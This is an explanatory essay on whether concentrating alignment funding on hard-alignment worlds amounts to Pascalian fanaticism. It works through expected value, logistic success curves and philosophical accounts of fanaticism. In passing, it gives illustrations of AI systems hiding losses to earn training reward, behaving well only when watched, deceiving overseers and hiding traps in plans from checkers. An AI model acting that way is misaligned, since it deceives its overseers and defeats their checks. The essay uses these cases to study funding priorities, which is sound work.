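# Is Concentrating Alignment Funding on Hard-Alignment Worlds a Form of Fanaticism?

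## The charge, the reply and the terms of the dispute

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. For example, a bookkeeping program is misaligned if the company wanted honest accounts but the program hides losses because tidy accounts earned it better scores in training. Companies, governments and charitable foundations fund alignment research without knowing how hard alignment is, and some funders favour research that would be useful only if the problem is hard. Critics can call this Pascalian, meaning a bet on a small probability that only enormous stakes could justify.

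Suppose a foundation has 10 million dollars to give and two proposals to choose from. The first team wants to improve reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method developers already use, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers like those they rate highly. The second team wants a mathematical theory of how training gives a system its goals, so that developers could know what a very capable system will pursue before they build it. The first team can probably show results within a year or two, while the second may have nothing usable for ten years. Developers may never need the second team's theory if the ordinary methods turn out to be good enough.

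### Easy, hard and near-hopeless worlds

Writers on alignment use "worlds" to mean ways things may be. There is only one real world, and nobody knows which description fits it.

In an easy-alignment world ("easy world" for short), ordinary methods and incentives very probably suffice. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes examples it calls optimistic scenarios, in which human feedback, together with a variant where an AI model supplies much of the feedback, is already largely enough. In a hard-alignment world ("hard world"), the methods developers would use anyway do not suffice, so success needs further research. For instance, a model might learn to behave well whenever it can tell that someone is checking, so more checking of the same sort would only make it better at passing. A near-hopeless world is a hard world in which success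 is very unlikely even with much more research. The extreme case is Anthropic's pessimistic scenarios, in which people cannot control a system broadly more capable than they are and must not build one.

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, has compared possible degrees of difficulty for alignment to building a steam engine, running the Apollo programme and settling P versus NP, an open problem in mathematics. His colleague Evan Hubinger uses this comparison in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Hubinger argues that developers are in the steam-engine world if they only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect. He thinks an Apollo-sized problem is still very possible, and he is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP.

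Whether a world counts as easy or hard depends on what developers would do anyway. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) ranks possible worlds by the technique that would be enough in each. Level 1 needs nothing special, level 2 needs human feedback, level 6 needs tools that inspect a model's internal workings, and level 8 needs theory. At level 10, alignment is impossible. In 2023, the techniques that developers applied to leading models were between levels 2 and 3. Suppose alignment needs level 5, where AI systems help with research on how to oversee other AI systems. The world is easy if developers would reach that level on their own, for commercial reasons or out of ordinary caution, and hard if they would not. Two people who agree on the level needed can therefore still give different probabilities that alignment is hard, because they disagree about what developers would do.

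### Research for the case where ordinary methods fail

Much existing work already fits the first proposal. Arb Research, which surveys technical AI safety every year, estimated in 2025 that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on adjusting models by optimising their outputs, work that most of the industry funds. The survey also lists the assumptions behind this work, including that alignment is easier to get than the relevant capabilities, that models find it hard to deceive people without practice, and that training for the behaviour developers want also removes the behaviour they don't want. If all the assumptions are true, the world is probably an easy one. Research for hard worlds addresses the case in which some of them are false.

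Much of this research is theoretical. The agendas in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the full text of the same survey, include agent foundations and the learning-theoretic agenda. Researchers in agent foundations look for mathematical definitions of concepts like agency and optimisation. Those pursuing the learning-theoretic agenda seek one theory of intelligent agents that covers both humans and AI systems and defines what it means for two agents to be aligned. Researchers working on Guaranteed-Safe AI attempt something closer to a complete solution, a system whose outputs come with a quantitative guarantee that they comply with a formal safety specification.

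*Ten Levels* explains why alignment researchers might need theory rather than more experiments. At level 8, dangerous behaviour either appears too quickly for anyone to respond or appears only once the system is in use. Experiments are therefore useless or unsafe, and researchers have to understand the behaviour before it appears. In an easy world there is no such failure to prevent, so a proof of safety adds little, but theory could still be of some use. The UK's AI Security Institute, in the *Learning Theory* part of its research agenda, mentions a model that does well in training and then acts unsafely in a different setting. Even a developer with only mild problems of that sort would want to know when to expect them.

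Hard-world research includes experiments as well as theory. Hubinger's own list of what the hard parts need is largely experimental. It includes interpretability, which means reading a model's internal workings, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. Researchers also sometimes disagree about which worlds their work is for. Arb Research's reviewers label many agendas by the case they target, and when they labelled Alex Altair's agent-foundations work "worst-case", he objected in the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* that it was "more like pessimistic-case".

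### Credence, stakes and expected value

The dispute over the second proposal is partly about arithmetic that involves three terms. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain. The stakes are the difference in value between the good outcome and the bad one. For a homeowner worried about fire, the stakes are roughly the price of the house. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with one chance in 100 of winning 500 dollars, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 5 dollars.

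Here is the same calculation for the second proposal, with invented numbers. The foundation has a credence of 0.3 that the world is hard, and it gives the theory a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning failure into success in a hard world. The overall chance that the theory makes this difference is therefore 3 in 100,000. If the stakes are the lives of the eight billion people now alive, the grant saves 240,000 lives in expectation, at about 42 dollars each.

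Then a sceptic persuades the foundation that one in 10,000 was far too high and that one in 100 billion is closer to the truth. The expected benefit falls to about a fortieth of one life, and the grant looks like very poor value. But a board member points out that extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and suggests counting 10 million billion future lives. This raises the expected benefit to 30,000 lives, at about 333 dollars each, so the foundation still makes the grant even though it accepts the sceptic's estimate.

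### The charge

Pascal's wager is the argument that one should believe in God, however improbable God's existence, because the reward would be infinite. Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), is a similar problem with a finite reward. A stranger asks for money and promises a reward so large that its tiny probability seems not to matter, and if the victim hesitates, the stranger can always raise the offer. AISafety.info's *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* explains that promising 10^100 times as much makes the offer less credible, but not 10^100 times less credible, so a person who simply maximises expected value ends up paying. Philosophers use "fanaticism" roughly to mean the view that any chance of a gain, however tiny, can outweigh a certain good if the gain is large enough.

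Critics have mostly aimed this comparison at concern about AI risk in general, and anyone who applies it to hard-world funding is largely borrowing that broader charge. The programmer Bram Cohen, who created BitTorrent, comes close to making the narrower charge in *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*. He imagines an alien who needs 20 dollars to repair a ship and promises a bazillion dollars' worth of resources in return, and he likens the alien to institutes that work on AI safety without building any AI. He would rather people worked on actual AI systems with a strong focus on safety, because he thinks it reasonable to expect that approaches suited to today's smaller problems will also suit the catastrophic ones. This is close to preferring the first proposal to the second. In the comments, Cohen wrote the argument as a product of three factors: the benefit of rescue, which is huge; the chance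 of an AI catastrophe in the normal course of things, which is "small but not tiny"; and the chance of certain researchers saving everyone, which is tiny.

Cohen does not discuss funders who deliberately pick out hard worlds, and a critic of those funders could go further than he does. The theory helps only if alignment is hard but not nearly hopeless, developers turn out to need this particular theory, the team finishes it in time, and developers then use it. Each condition lowers the probability. The foundation also has few of the usual ways of finding out that a research programme is no good. If today's models behave well, the team can reply that its work was never meant for them, and if ten years pass without a result, it can reply that hard problems take time. The case for the proposal rests on the size of the stakes, and the same case could be made for any other proposal that came with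 a story about saving the world.

Cohen argues that if a planet's inhabitants paid everyone who claimed to be a stranded alien, its productivity would collapse to almost nothing as the resources went to con artists. He advises asking for some evidence before paying. A foundation that gives mainly because the stakes are high will find this advice hard to follow.

### The reply

Defenders answer that the probabilities are far larger than those in a Pascal's mugging. People who think about the question often give hard alignment a credence of 10 to 50 percent, and anyone would take a 10 percent chance of a house fire seriously. Issawiki's *Pascal's mugging and AI safety* notes that some people call 1 percent a very small probability, but a mugging involves probabilities like one in 3^^^3, a number Yudkowsky described as a tower of exponents more than seven trillion 3s high. On this view, ordinary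 expected-value calculations work fine at 1 percent.

AISafety.info argues that if there is a good reason to think an AI catastrophe extremely improbable, critics should present that reason instead of invoking Pascal. Likewise, a critic who puts the probability of hard worlds at one in a billion needs to explain why, and the good behaviour of current models is not obviously enough. Hubinger thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, but he points out that people can still check these models' work by reading it. He thinks the hard problem begins with systems whose work is too complex for people to check, and developers have not really faced that problem yet.

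Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, defends a different probability, the chance of a breakthrough in safety research. Wiblin claims that this chance is small but real, like the chance that a single vote affects an election or that a single researcher finds a cure for malaria, and few people would call voting a Pascal's mugging.

The two defences are easy to confuse, as an exchange under Cohen's post shows. A commenter objected that, according to many surveys, belief in a 5 percent or higher chance of AI-driven extinction is extremely widespread, so nobody needs huge stakes to make up for a tiny probability. The commenter asked Cohen to retract, and Cohen refused. After another round of replies, the commenter saw that Cohen's tiny number was the chance that supporting dedicated safety organisations would prevent a catastrophe, not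 the chance of the catastrophe itself. The commenter wrote "Fair enough on that logic", then argued that coordinating to stop building AI had a better chance than any particular researcher's plan.

### Three questions that decide the matter

The figure of 10 to 50 percent refers only to the probability of hard worlds. The commenter's surveys measured p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. The two differ because a reckless company could still cause a catastrophe in an easy world, and researchers might find the solution in time in a hard one. Near-hopeless worlds count as hard but need separate treatment, because a research grant can do very little in them.

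Cohen and Wiblin disagree about how likely this grant is to help if the world is hard, and a high credence in hard worlds does not settle that question. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, makes the point about catastrophe in general: a disaster can be very likely while any one person's chance of averting it is tiny, and the charge depends on that chance. A grant can also do harm. According to *Ten Levels*, work on an insufficient technique may at worst make AI systems more capable while concealing their misbehaviour, which in a hard world would count against the first proposal rather than the second.

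The second proposal resembles the mugger's offer if the foundation compares it with 10 million dollars' worth of malaria nets, because the choice is then between a long shot and something close to a sure thing. The comparison with the first proposal is different, because that proposal's chance of averting a catastrophe could also be tiny. In an easy world the ordinary methods very probably suffice, so the first team's improvements will seldom decide whether catastrophe comes, and in a hard world those improvements may well not be enough. The first proposal's surer benefits are of another kind, such as more reliable products and fewer everyday harms. A critic who prefers it has to say whether the money is for those benefits or for averting catastrophe. If it is for averting catastrophe, both proposals are long shots, and the disagreement is about which is less likely to succeed.

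The foundation could also split the money. *Saturating the difficulty levels of alignment* suggests, as a rule of thumb, spreading people's work across difficulty levels in line with the uncertainty about how hard alignment is. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from 2023, expects the plan to improve current methods step by step to work in many worlds "but very much not all", and concludes that it should not be the only plan. Someone could agree and still deny that the second team should get all of the next $10 million.

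## Why funders aim at worlds where alignment is hard

In September 2024 Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, an organisation that supports basic research on intelligent behaviour. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd (2024) wrote that some of this research had a low chance of succeeding but might be critical in "worst case" scenarios. In one, developers plan to have an early, fairly limited AI system do alignment research for them, and the plan fails. In another, AI systems become far more capable much faster than Kidd expected. He gave the money even though he thought MATS's own mix, about half basic and half applied research, was the better overall strategy.

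The case for funding research on these scenarios, which Kidd did not claim were likely, depends on leverage, meaning how much a fixed amount of extra work raises the probability of success in a given world. Extra work has almost nothing left to fix where success is nearly certain, and it probably won't be enough where success is nearly impossible. The most useful place to work is somewhere in between, and for someone fairly optimistic about alignment, that means a world worse than the one they expect.

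### The logistic success curve

Ten years after his essay on Pascal's mugging, Yudkowsky (2017) put the idea into a dialogue about computer security, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Amber has invested in a company building drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Its head plans to think about security once the prototype works. Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to talk to him, because raising the chance of secure drones from 0 to 10 percent would be worth a great deal. Coral replies that effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, tactful advice might make success five times as likely, but odds of 200,000 to 1 against still round to a 0.0 percent chance. She would be more interested in a project with a 15 percent chance, because hard work could raise that to 30 or even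 80 percent.

The same fivefold improvement in the odds raises a 15 percent chance to about 47 percent and a 99 percent chance to 99.8 percent. So the project in the middle gains about 32 percentage points, the safe one less than one point, and the drone company 0.0004 points.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, applied the curve to alignment. Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, supposes that humanity's chance of success, P, is a logistic function of how much progress researchers have made minus how hard the problem is:

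P = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − progress))

When progress equals difficulty, P is 0.5. Each further unit of progress multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7. P rises in an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. A small gain in progress raises P by roughly the size of the gain times P(1 − P). That factor is 0.25 at even odds and 0.0099 when P is 1 percent or 99 percent, so the same small gain raises P about 25 times as much at even odds as it does at 1 or 99 percent.

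### Three worlds and one gain in progress

Suppose a funder gives credences of 70 percent to an easy world, 20 percent to a hard one and 10 percent to a near-hopeless one. The chance of success is 99 percent in the easy world, 50 percent in the hard one and 1 percent in the near-hopeless one. The 50 percent is the chance that the whole field finds what it needs in time. New research then adds 0.1 to progress in all three worlds, which improves the odds of success by about a tenth. All these numbers are illustrative.

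| World | Credence | Chance of success | P(1 − P) | Added to overall chance of success | Share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | 99% | 0.0099 | 0.0007 | 12% |
| Hard | 20% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.0050 | 86% |
| Near-hopeless | 10% | 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 2% |

Each figure in the fifth column is the credence times P(1 − P) times 0.1. The hard world has a fifth of the credence but accounts for about 86 percent of the benefit.

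Intuition is most likely to go wrong about the near-hopeless world. Before the new research, this funder's overall probability of failure is 20.6 percent. The near-hopeless world accounts for 9.9 percentage points of that, almost half, but only 2 percent of the benefit. Sending money wherever catastrophe seems most likely is therefore different from sending it where it changes the most.

The hard world still has about 69 percent of the benefit if the chance of success there is 10 percent instead of 50. The result is much more sensitive to how often ordinary methods work in the easy world. If they work 90 percent of the time instead of 99, the easy world adds 0.0063, which is more than the hard world's 0.0050. Many people would still say that methods with a 90 percent success rate "very probably suffice". So an optimist who wants to fund hard-world research on these grounds has to be very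 optimistic about easy worlds. A low enough credence in hard worlds would also reverse the preference.

The table also assumes that success is equally valuable in every world. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, warns against this assumption in a related debate about whether to prepare for advanced AI arriving soon or later. It argues that funders should multiply the reduction in risk by the value of the future they would save, which may differ between scenarios. Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover is worth 30 to 50 percent more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if this happens by 2027. Lowering the risk by one point in the later scenario would therefore do as much good as lowering it by up to 1.5 points in the earlier one. Forethought calls its note rough and says it isn't confident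 in the conclusions. Even if its estimate is right, differences of that size would not change which world the table favours, because success in the easy world would have to be worth about seven times as much as success in the hard world to close the gap.

### What optimists and pessimists should work on

Shlegeris observes that many prominent alignment researchers put p(doom) well below 50 percent, and that this is basically why they often focus on scenarios worse than they expect. By the same reasoning, anyone above 50 percent should focus on scenarios better than they expect.

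A pessimist might give the easy world 5 percent, the hard world 25 percent and the near-hopeless world 70 percent, with the same chances of success as before. This person's p(doom) is about 82 percent, against about 21 percent for the optimist in the table. The hard world is worse than the optimist expects and better than the pessimist expects, but it accounts for 86 percent of the benefit for the optimist and 89 percent for the pessimist. The two should therefore fund much the same research.

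This reasoning differs from Pascal's mugging because the curve compares worlds with roughly equal stakes. No enormous reward makes up for long odds, so a world with a one-in-a-million chance of success gets almost no weight. Critics can still say that the whole enterprise, or any single grant, has long odds. But someone who funds hard worlds because of the curve is looking for worlds where success is most in doubt, and would turn down a near-hopeless one for the same reason that Coral turned down the drone company.

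Shlegeris also separates leverage from reasons to believe that things will go badly. Suppose ten people check the plans of a misaligned AI system for hidden traps. Even if very few possible plans contain a trap that all ten would miss, the system is looking for exactly those plans. This is an argument that the bad outcome is likely, and anyone who makes it should defend the probability. A researcher who picks a bad scenario for its leverage should instead answer the charge that it is far-fetched by agreeing that it is surprisingly bad and explaining that extra work matters most there. Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, suggested separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to focus on the worlds where they do. People who call hard-world funding paranoid are often answering the first question when the funder has only taken a position on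 the second.

Pessimists may also be tempted to plan as if an unlikely assumption were true. Towards the end of Yudkowsky's dialogue, Amber suggests assuming that everything Coral says is false, since Amber can only win if it is. Coral replies that a person could maybe do this once in a lifetime, for a single unlikely assumption. Doing it more often is "sheer madness", because the unlikely assumptions pile up. Three independent assumptions with a 20 percent chance each have less than a 1 percent chance of all being true, so someone who makes all three is planning for a world that almost certainly isn't the real one. A pessimist can take Shlegeris's advice and avoid this mistake by keeping the hard world's probability in the calculation. In the example above, the pessimist still gives the hard world a 25 percent chance, however much work they do on it.

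A pessimist can also use the same arithmetic to justify staying with the harder problem, by multiplying their credence in hard worlds by what they can achieve there and comparing the result with the same product for easy worlds. Some people see AI advancing quickly and conclude that they may as well act as if alignment is easy, because if it is hard everyone is doomed anyway. A researcher who thinks hard worlds are likely, and who has a plan that might work in them, may still find the product for hard worlds larger. That researcher accepts Shlegeris's method but thinks the hard worlds are less hopeless. If the pessimist's 70 percent belongs to worlds where success has a 10 percent chance instead of a 1 percent chance, the benefit there rises about ninefold, from 0.0007 to 0.0063. The result then depends heavily on the 10 percent estimate, which is often made by the person who proposed the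 plan.

*Different senses of alignment by default* makes the case for middling worlds without using the curve. It divides opinion about alignment into five views. On the first, intelligence tends to bring good behaviour with it. On the second, companies avoid misaligned products because such products lose money. On the third, the market also needs help from ordinary caution, social norms and the usual regulation, but nothing more. On the fourth, alignment will fail without special effort, but a feasible amount would be enough. On the fifth, only drastic limits on AI development would prevent a catastrophe. The essay calls the worlds where people's choices make the most difference "affectable worlds", and it ranks the fourth view's worlds as the most affectable, even though the writer's credence in them is a bit below 50 percent. These are roughly the worlds where alignment is hard but not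 nearly hopeless.

LessWrong, a discussion forum, automatically rejected this essay under a rule against text written with the help of language models, and the essay's remarks about who holds which view deserve some caution. These include the claim that most AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving, a large funder, appear to presuppose the fourth view. The argument itself is sound enough, and it adds a point missing from the table. Under the fifth view, the situation is nearly hopeless and research is a poor use of money, but political spending may be a good one because an international agreement to stop might have some effect. Another concern in the essay is that policies designed for the fifth view could do harm if the fourth is correct.

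### The cryptographer's reason

Researchers sometimes assume the worst for a reason unrelated to leverage. Shlegeris recounts that when cryptographers were inventing public-key cryptography, they asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper could read every message between them. They didn't think someone was always listening, but a method that defeats a constant eavesdropper also defeats an occasional one. If no method could do it, they would learn that people had to keep eavesdroppers out in some other way. Alignment researchers do something similar when they design a training scheme on the assumption that nobody can read a model's internal workings. They expect to have some tools for this, but they want a scheme that would work without them.

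This argument can hold even if the worst case is very unlikely, since the solution is supposed to be useful in milder cases too. It is a good answer to the objection that hard-world research is wasted if alignment turns out to be easy, but a weaker reason to fund that research to prevent a catastrophe. In the three-world example, even a perfect solution could add only 0.7 percentage points in the easy world, where success is already very likely, compared with 10 in the hard world. Covering milder cases is worth more when those cases are still hard, for instance if a funder doesn't know whether ordinary methods will fail because models learn to deceive their overseers or because the overseers can't follow the models' work.

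A worst-case assumption can also make a problem impossible. No machine-learning method predicts well if the data could be anything, so researchers have to choose which part of the situation to be pessimistic about. Shlegeris would defend a pessimistic assumption only until someone convinced him that it made the problem unsolvable. But the worst case is often simpler to describe than a realistic one, and theorems about it are often easier to prove.

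Another difficulty is the extra time a thorough alignment method might take. Coral estimates that building a secure version of a new system takes at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less, and she calls this very optimistic. If a thorough alignment method added a similar delay, a developer in an easy world might reasonably skip it, and a developer in a hard world who thought the world was easy might skip it too. The method would then protect neither world, even if it could work in both.

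### Progress that comes in steps

On a smooth logistic curve, every bit of research improves the odds slightly, but alignment might have thresholds instead. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes an optimistic scenario in which developers first build AI agents that they can trust as they would the most reliable and competent people alive, then direct those agents to solve the remaining problems of aligning vastly superhuman systems. If so, research that gets developers over the first threshold is enormously valuable, and the agents could do most of the later work themselves. The theory team with its ten-year plan might finish just as the agents made it redundant, or people might need its theory to check the agents' work.

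*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* also describes something more like a staircase, with big jumps, by a rough estimate, between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. Suppose developers would reach level 5 on their own, and a funder thinks there is a 20 percent chance that alignment needs exactly level 6. Completing level 6 would raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points, but research that gets halfway adds nothing until someone finishes it. If alignment needs level 8, completing level 6 doesn't prevent the catastrophe either, although it may help researchers reach level 8, since later techniques build on earlier ones.

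With steps like these, success in any one world is either out of reach or assured, so no world has a 50 percent chance. The leverage argument still holds in a different form, because the funder doesn't know where the threshold is. The value of extra funding then depends on how likely the funder thinks it is that the threshold lies just beyond what the field would reach anyway. This is consistent with Olah's advice, as *Ten Levels* reports it, to promote any method past the present margin of safety research if it lowers the risk in some scenarios and nobody would otherwise work on it. This reasoning favours work on the next unsolved level more clearly than theory for level 8, unless that theory would also solve the levels in between.

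### Worlds that get less research

The horizontal axis of the curve measures progress, but it isn't clear how much progress a given amount of work produces. In the comments on a Global Priorities Project essay about how fast AI might advance, one participant thought an S-shaped curve was plausible if equal distances along the axis represent equal multiples of work. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 would then be the same amount of progress as going from 1,000 to 2,000. An extra year of work would produce more progress when less work had already been done, so the point where it is most useful would shift from the middle of the curve towards the left, where success is less likely.

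The correction applies when one world gets less research than another before developers need the answer. If the worlds differ only in difficulty, the field has done the same amount of research in each, an extra year moves it equally far, and the ranking in the table stands. *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk* quotes an argument that each extra piece of work counts for more if developers need a solution sooner, because researchers will have done less by then and returns diminish. But a theory that takes ten years is useless in a world that needs it in three. One scenario in which Kidd thought basic research might prove critical was having more time than he expected.

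### How many worlds are in the middle

The argument depends on there being a reasonable number of worlds in which success is in doubt. *Optimism, AI risk, and EA blind spots* tentatively suggests that there may not be many, because in many possible worlds the problem seems either to solve itself or never to arise, and in many others it seems to be already too late to change course.

A funder's overall p(doom) doesn't determine how much alignment research is worth to them. Two funders could both put it at 50 percent for different reasons. The first is sure that the world is hard and that the chance of success is 50 percent. The second thinks the world is equally likely to be easy, with a 99 percent chance of success, or near-hopeless, with a 1 percent chance. A gain in progress of 0.1 is worth 0.025 to the first funder and about 0.001 to the second, so research is worth about 25 times as much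 to the first.

A reply to Kidd in the comments on *Why I funded PIBBSS* comes close to the second funder's view. The commenter suspected that even if theorists did good work, developers would press ahead with much easier methods that rely on AI improving gradually. In that case, he thought, people are probably fine if AI does improve gradually and die if it improves suddenly, and the theory makes no difference either way. He did think the theory might be useful after a long slowdown in AI, or for overseeing alignment research done by AI systems, and found the second possibility the most persuasive argument for this kind of work. He added that work with a low probability of mattering can still be valuable at the margin. The comment and the essay give little evidence that the middle is thin, but they do show that a funder has to argue for the middle and can't infer it from expert disagreement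 about whether alignment is easy.

### Whether the same research helps in every world

In the three-world example, the new research adds 0.1 to progress in every world, but real projects help more in some worlds than in others. The foundation is choosing between the human-feedback team and the theory team. If the feedback team adds 0.1 in the easy world and only 0.02 in the hard one, it contributes 0.0007 through the easy world and 0.0010 through the hard world, for a total of 0.0017. If the theory team succeeds, and adds 0.1 in the hard world and nothing elsewhere, it contributes 0.0050. These gains are far larger than 10 million dollars could plausibly buy, but only their relative size matters here.

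The theory team has the larger expected contribution if it is certain to succeed. If it has a one-in-ten chance of success, its expected contribution is 0.0005, less than a third of the feedback team's. The two teams break even if its chance is about one in three. Surprisingly, the feedback team also does most of its good in the hard world, even though it set out to improve an ordinary method and makes little progress there. The foundation can use the curve to decide which world to think about, but it still has to find out which project makes more progress in that world, rather than assume it is the one with "worst case" in its description.

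Defenders of basic research argue that it may help in more worlds than its label suggests. In another reply to *Why I funded PIBBSS*, the person who had led that year's PIBBSS fellowship said that breakthroughs in understanding agency, minds and learning would be valuable in a range of scenarios, and would probably inform work on current systems soon. If so, the theory team should get some credit in the easy world, though the table shows that this credit can be worth very little. A co-founder of PIBBSS was less comfortable about theory on its own. She had seen many intriguing theoretical ideas lead to nothing tangible because no experiments guided them. She thought that theorists working without experiments are badly placed to know whether they are making progress. If she is right, a number like 0.1 in the hard world's row is difficult to estimate.

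### Whether anyone can measure difficulty

The formula subtracts difficulty from progress, which makes sense only if both are measured in the same unit, and nobody has defined one. *Ten Levels* ranks its levels but does not claim that they are evenly spaced, so the difference between level 3 and level 6 isn't a quantity that can go into an equation. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* also states that there is no consensus on how difficult alignment is. The chances of success in the table are therefore judgements, and the curve is a way of reasoning about them consistently.

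Worlds with middling odds stand out less when the funder is unsure what the odds are. Suppose the funder in the example isn't sure that the hard world has even odds, and thinks 5, 50 and 95 percent equally likely. The average of P(1 − P) over those three is 0.115, less than half of 0.25, and the hard world's share of the benefit falls from 86 percent to about 74. In the exchange on the Global Priorities Project essay, the participant who discussed the axis made a similar point. None of the arguments about how difficult alignment is seemed very robust to them, so they favoured spreading credence over a wide range of difficulties and letting the curve adjust one's priorities only modestly. That caution also applies to the percentages calculated here.

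Some research could reduce the uncertainty about how hard alignment is. *Ten Levels* recommends thorough testing of the most advanced systems, partly because it could reveal a pessimistic scenario while there was still time to act. Strategies that work well in an easy world can be dangerous in a hard one, so knowing the difficulty would make it much easier to choose between them. A funder who learned that alignment was easy could move the money to work on AI misuse and other problems, and one who learned that it was near-hopeless could spend it on persuading governments to stop AI development.

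## What makes a choice fanatical

A choice is called fanatical when it gives up a certain good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Philosophers disagree about whether such a choice is a mistake, and their definition of fanaticism is stricter than the everyday one.

### Dyson's Wager

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, describes a donor choosing which of two charities to give 2,000 dollars. One buys bednets and will certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other pays for research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the very distant future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, such computers could run happy minds forever. There is a tiny chance that the research will succeed only because of this donation. The physicist Freeman Dyson first suggested positronium computers, so Wilkinson calls the choice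 Dyson's Wager.

Suppose the chance is 1 in 10^100. A donor who maximises expected value would still pay for the research, even if the bednets would save a billion people, because infinitely many happy lives are at stake. Wilkinson finds this choice counterintuitive but goes on to defend it.

His definition of fanaticism doesn't need infinite prizes. Fanaticism is the claim that for any probability e above 0, however small, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V large enough that:

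V with probability e, and otherwise 0, is better than v for certain.

Someone who maximises expected value prefers the gamble whenever e × V is greater than v, or equivalently, whenever V is greater than v/e. If v is one life, V has to be more than a million lives when e is one in a million, and more than 10^100 lives when e is 1 in 10^100.

V comes last in the definition and can depend on e and v, so a fanatic doesn't have to accept every long shot. Someone who saves one person for certain rather than take a one-in-a-million chance of saving half a million people may still be a fanatic, because the gamble saves only half a life in expectation and they might accept it for a larger prize. Someone who prefers a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten million people to saving one person for certain may not be a fanatic, because they might refuse every chance below one in a billion, whatever the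 prize. No single bet can prove that someone is a fanatic, because fanaticism requires that for every value of e, however small, some prize is large enough for them to take the gamble.

It also depends on Wilkinson's assumption that the value of an outcome grows without limit as the number of happy lives grows. If extra lives add less and less value, so that the total approaches a ceiling, no V is large enough for some small probabilities. A person who values lives this way can maximise expected value without being a fanatic.

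### Rare events and unbelievable theories

Pascal's mugging shows how someone could take money from a person whose choices fit this definition. Nick Bostrom published a version in 2009, two years after Yudkowsky's. As Kaczmarek explains in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Bostrom's mugger first asks the victim how likely he is to keep his promise, whatever he promises. Suppose the victim answers one in a quadrillion, which is e, and values the money in their wallet as much as one happy day, which is v. The mugger then sets V by promising ten quadrillion happy days, which are worth ten days in expectation. Bostrom meant to show that something is wrong with any theory on which the victim should pay.

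Kaczmarek thinks that people refuse the mugger for a reason other than the size of the probability. He compares two cases. In Mugger, a shifty man asks for someone's pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. She promises to release the medicine in return for the same pocket change, but only if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would refuse the man but accept the warlord's offer, and he expects many people to agree. He stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, so expected value can't explain the difference.

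His explanation is that snow in Los Angeles would be a rare event in a world that works as people think it does, while a successful spell would mean they were badly wrong about how it works. A fair coin landing heads ten times in a row is like the snow, because the chance is only 1 in 1,024 but nobody would have to change their mind about how coins work.

Kaczmarek first considers letting people ignore any outcome that conflicts with their best understanding of the world. He rejects this because people are often unsure which understanding is best. Suppose someone is evenly torn between two theories of quantum gravity and has built a device that will destroy the world if one theory is true and do nothing if the other is. Destruction conflicts with one of the theories, but it would be outrageous to ignore that possibility and switch the device on. His final test therefore lets a person ignore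 an outcome, however large the prize, only if it happens solely in theories that they scarcely believe and that together receive a tiny share of their credence.

A fanatic can accept this test, keep their money in Mugger and still play in Moonshot. But the test permits people to ignore outlandish outcomes without requiring them to. Kaczmarek admits that someone could then choose the worse of two equally unlikely magical bets by ignoring the prize in the better one and counting the prize in the other. The test also needs its own cut-off for how little credence in a theory is too little. It does explain, though, why the same small probability can seem silly in one argument and serious in another.

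### The devil's 50,000 offers

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) explains why fanaticism is hard to avoid. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. This seems a good deal, so the person accepts. The devil then offers 100 years with probability 0.999 × 0.999, and the person accepts again. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years of happy life, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

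Each swap made the prize ten times as large and reduced its probability by only 0.1 percent, so each seemed an improvement. But hardly anyone would trade the first ticket directly for the last. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has to accept one of three unattractive conclusions:

- **Timidity**: at some point a slight fall in the probability of a prize outweighs any increase in its size, however great, so the person may refuse a swap.
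- **Recklessness**: an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize is better than any certain good, so the last ticket can be better than the first. This is almost the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism.
- **Non-transitivity**: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Every swap can then be an improvement although the last ticket is no better than the first.

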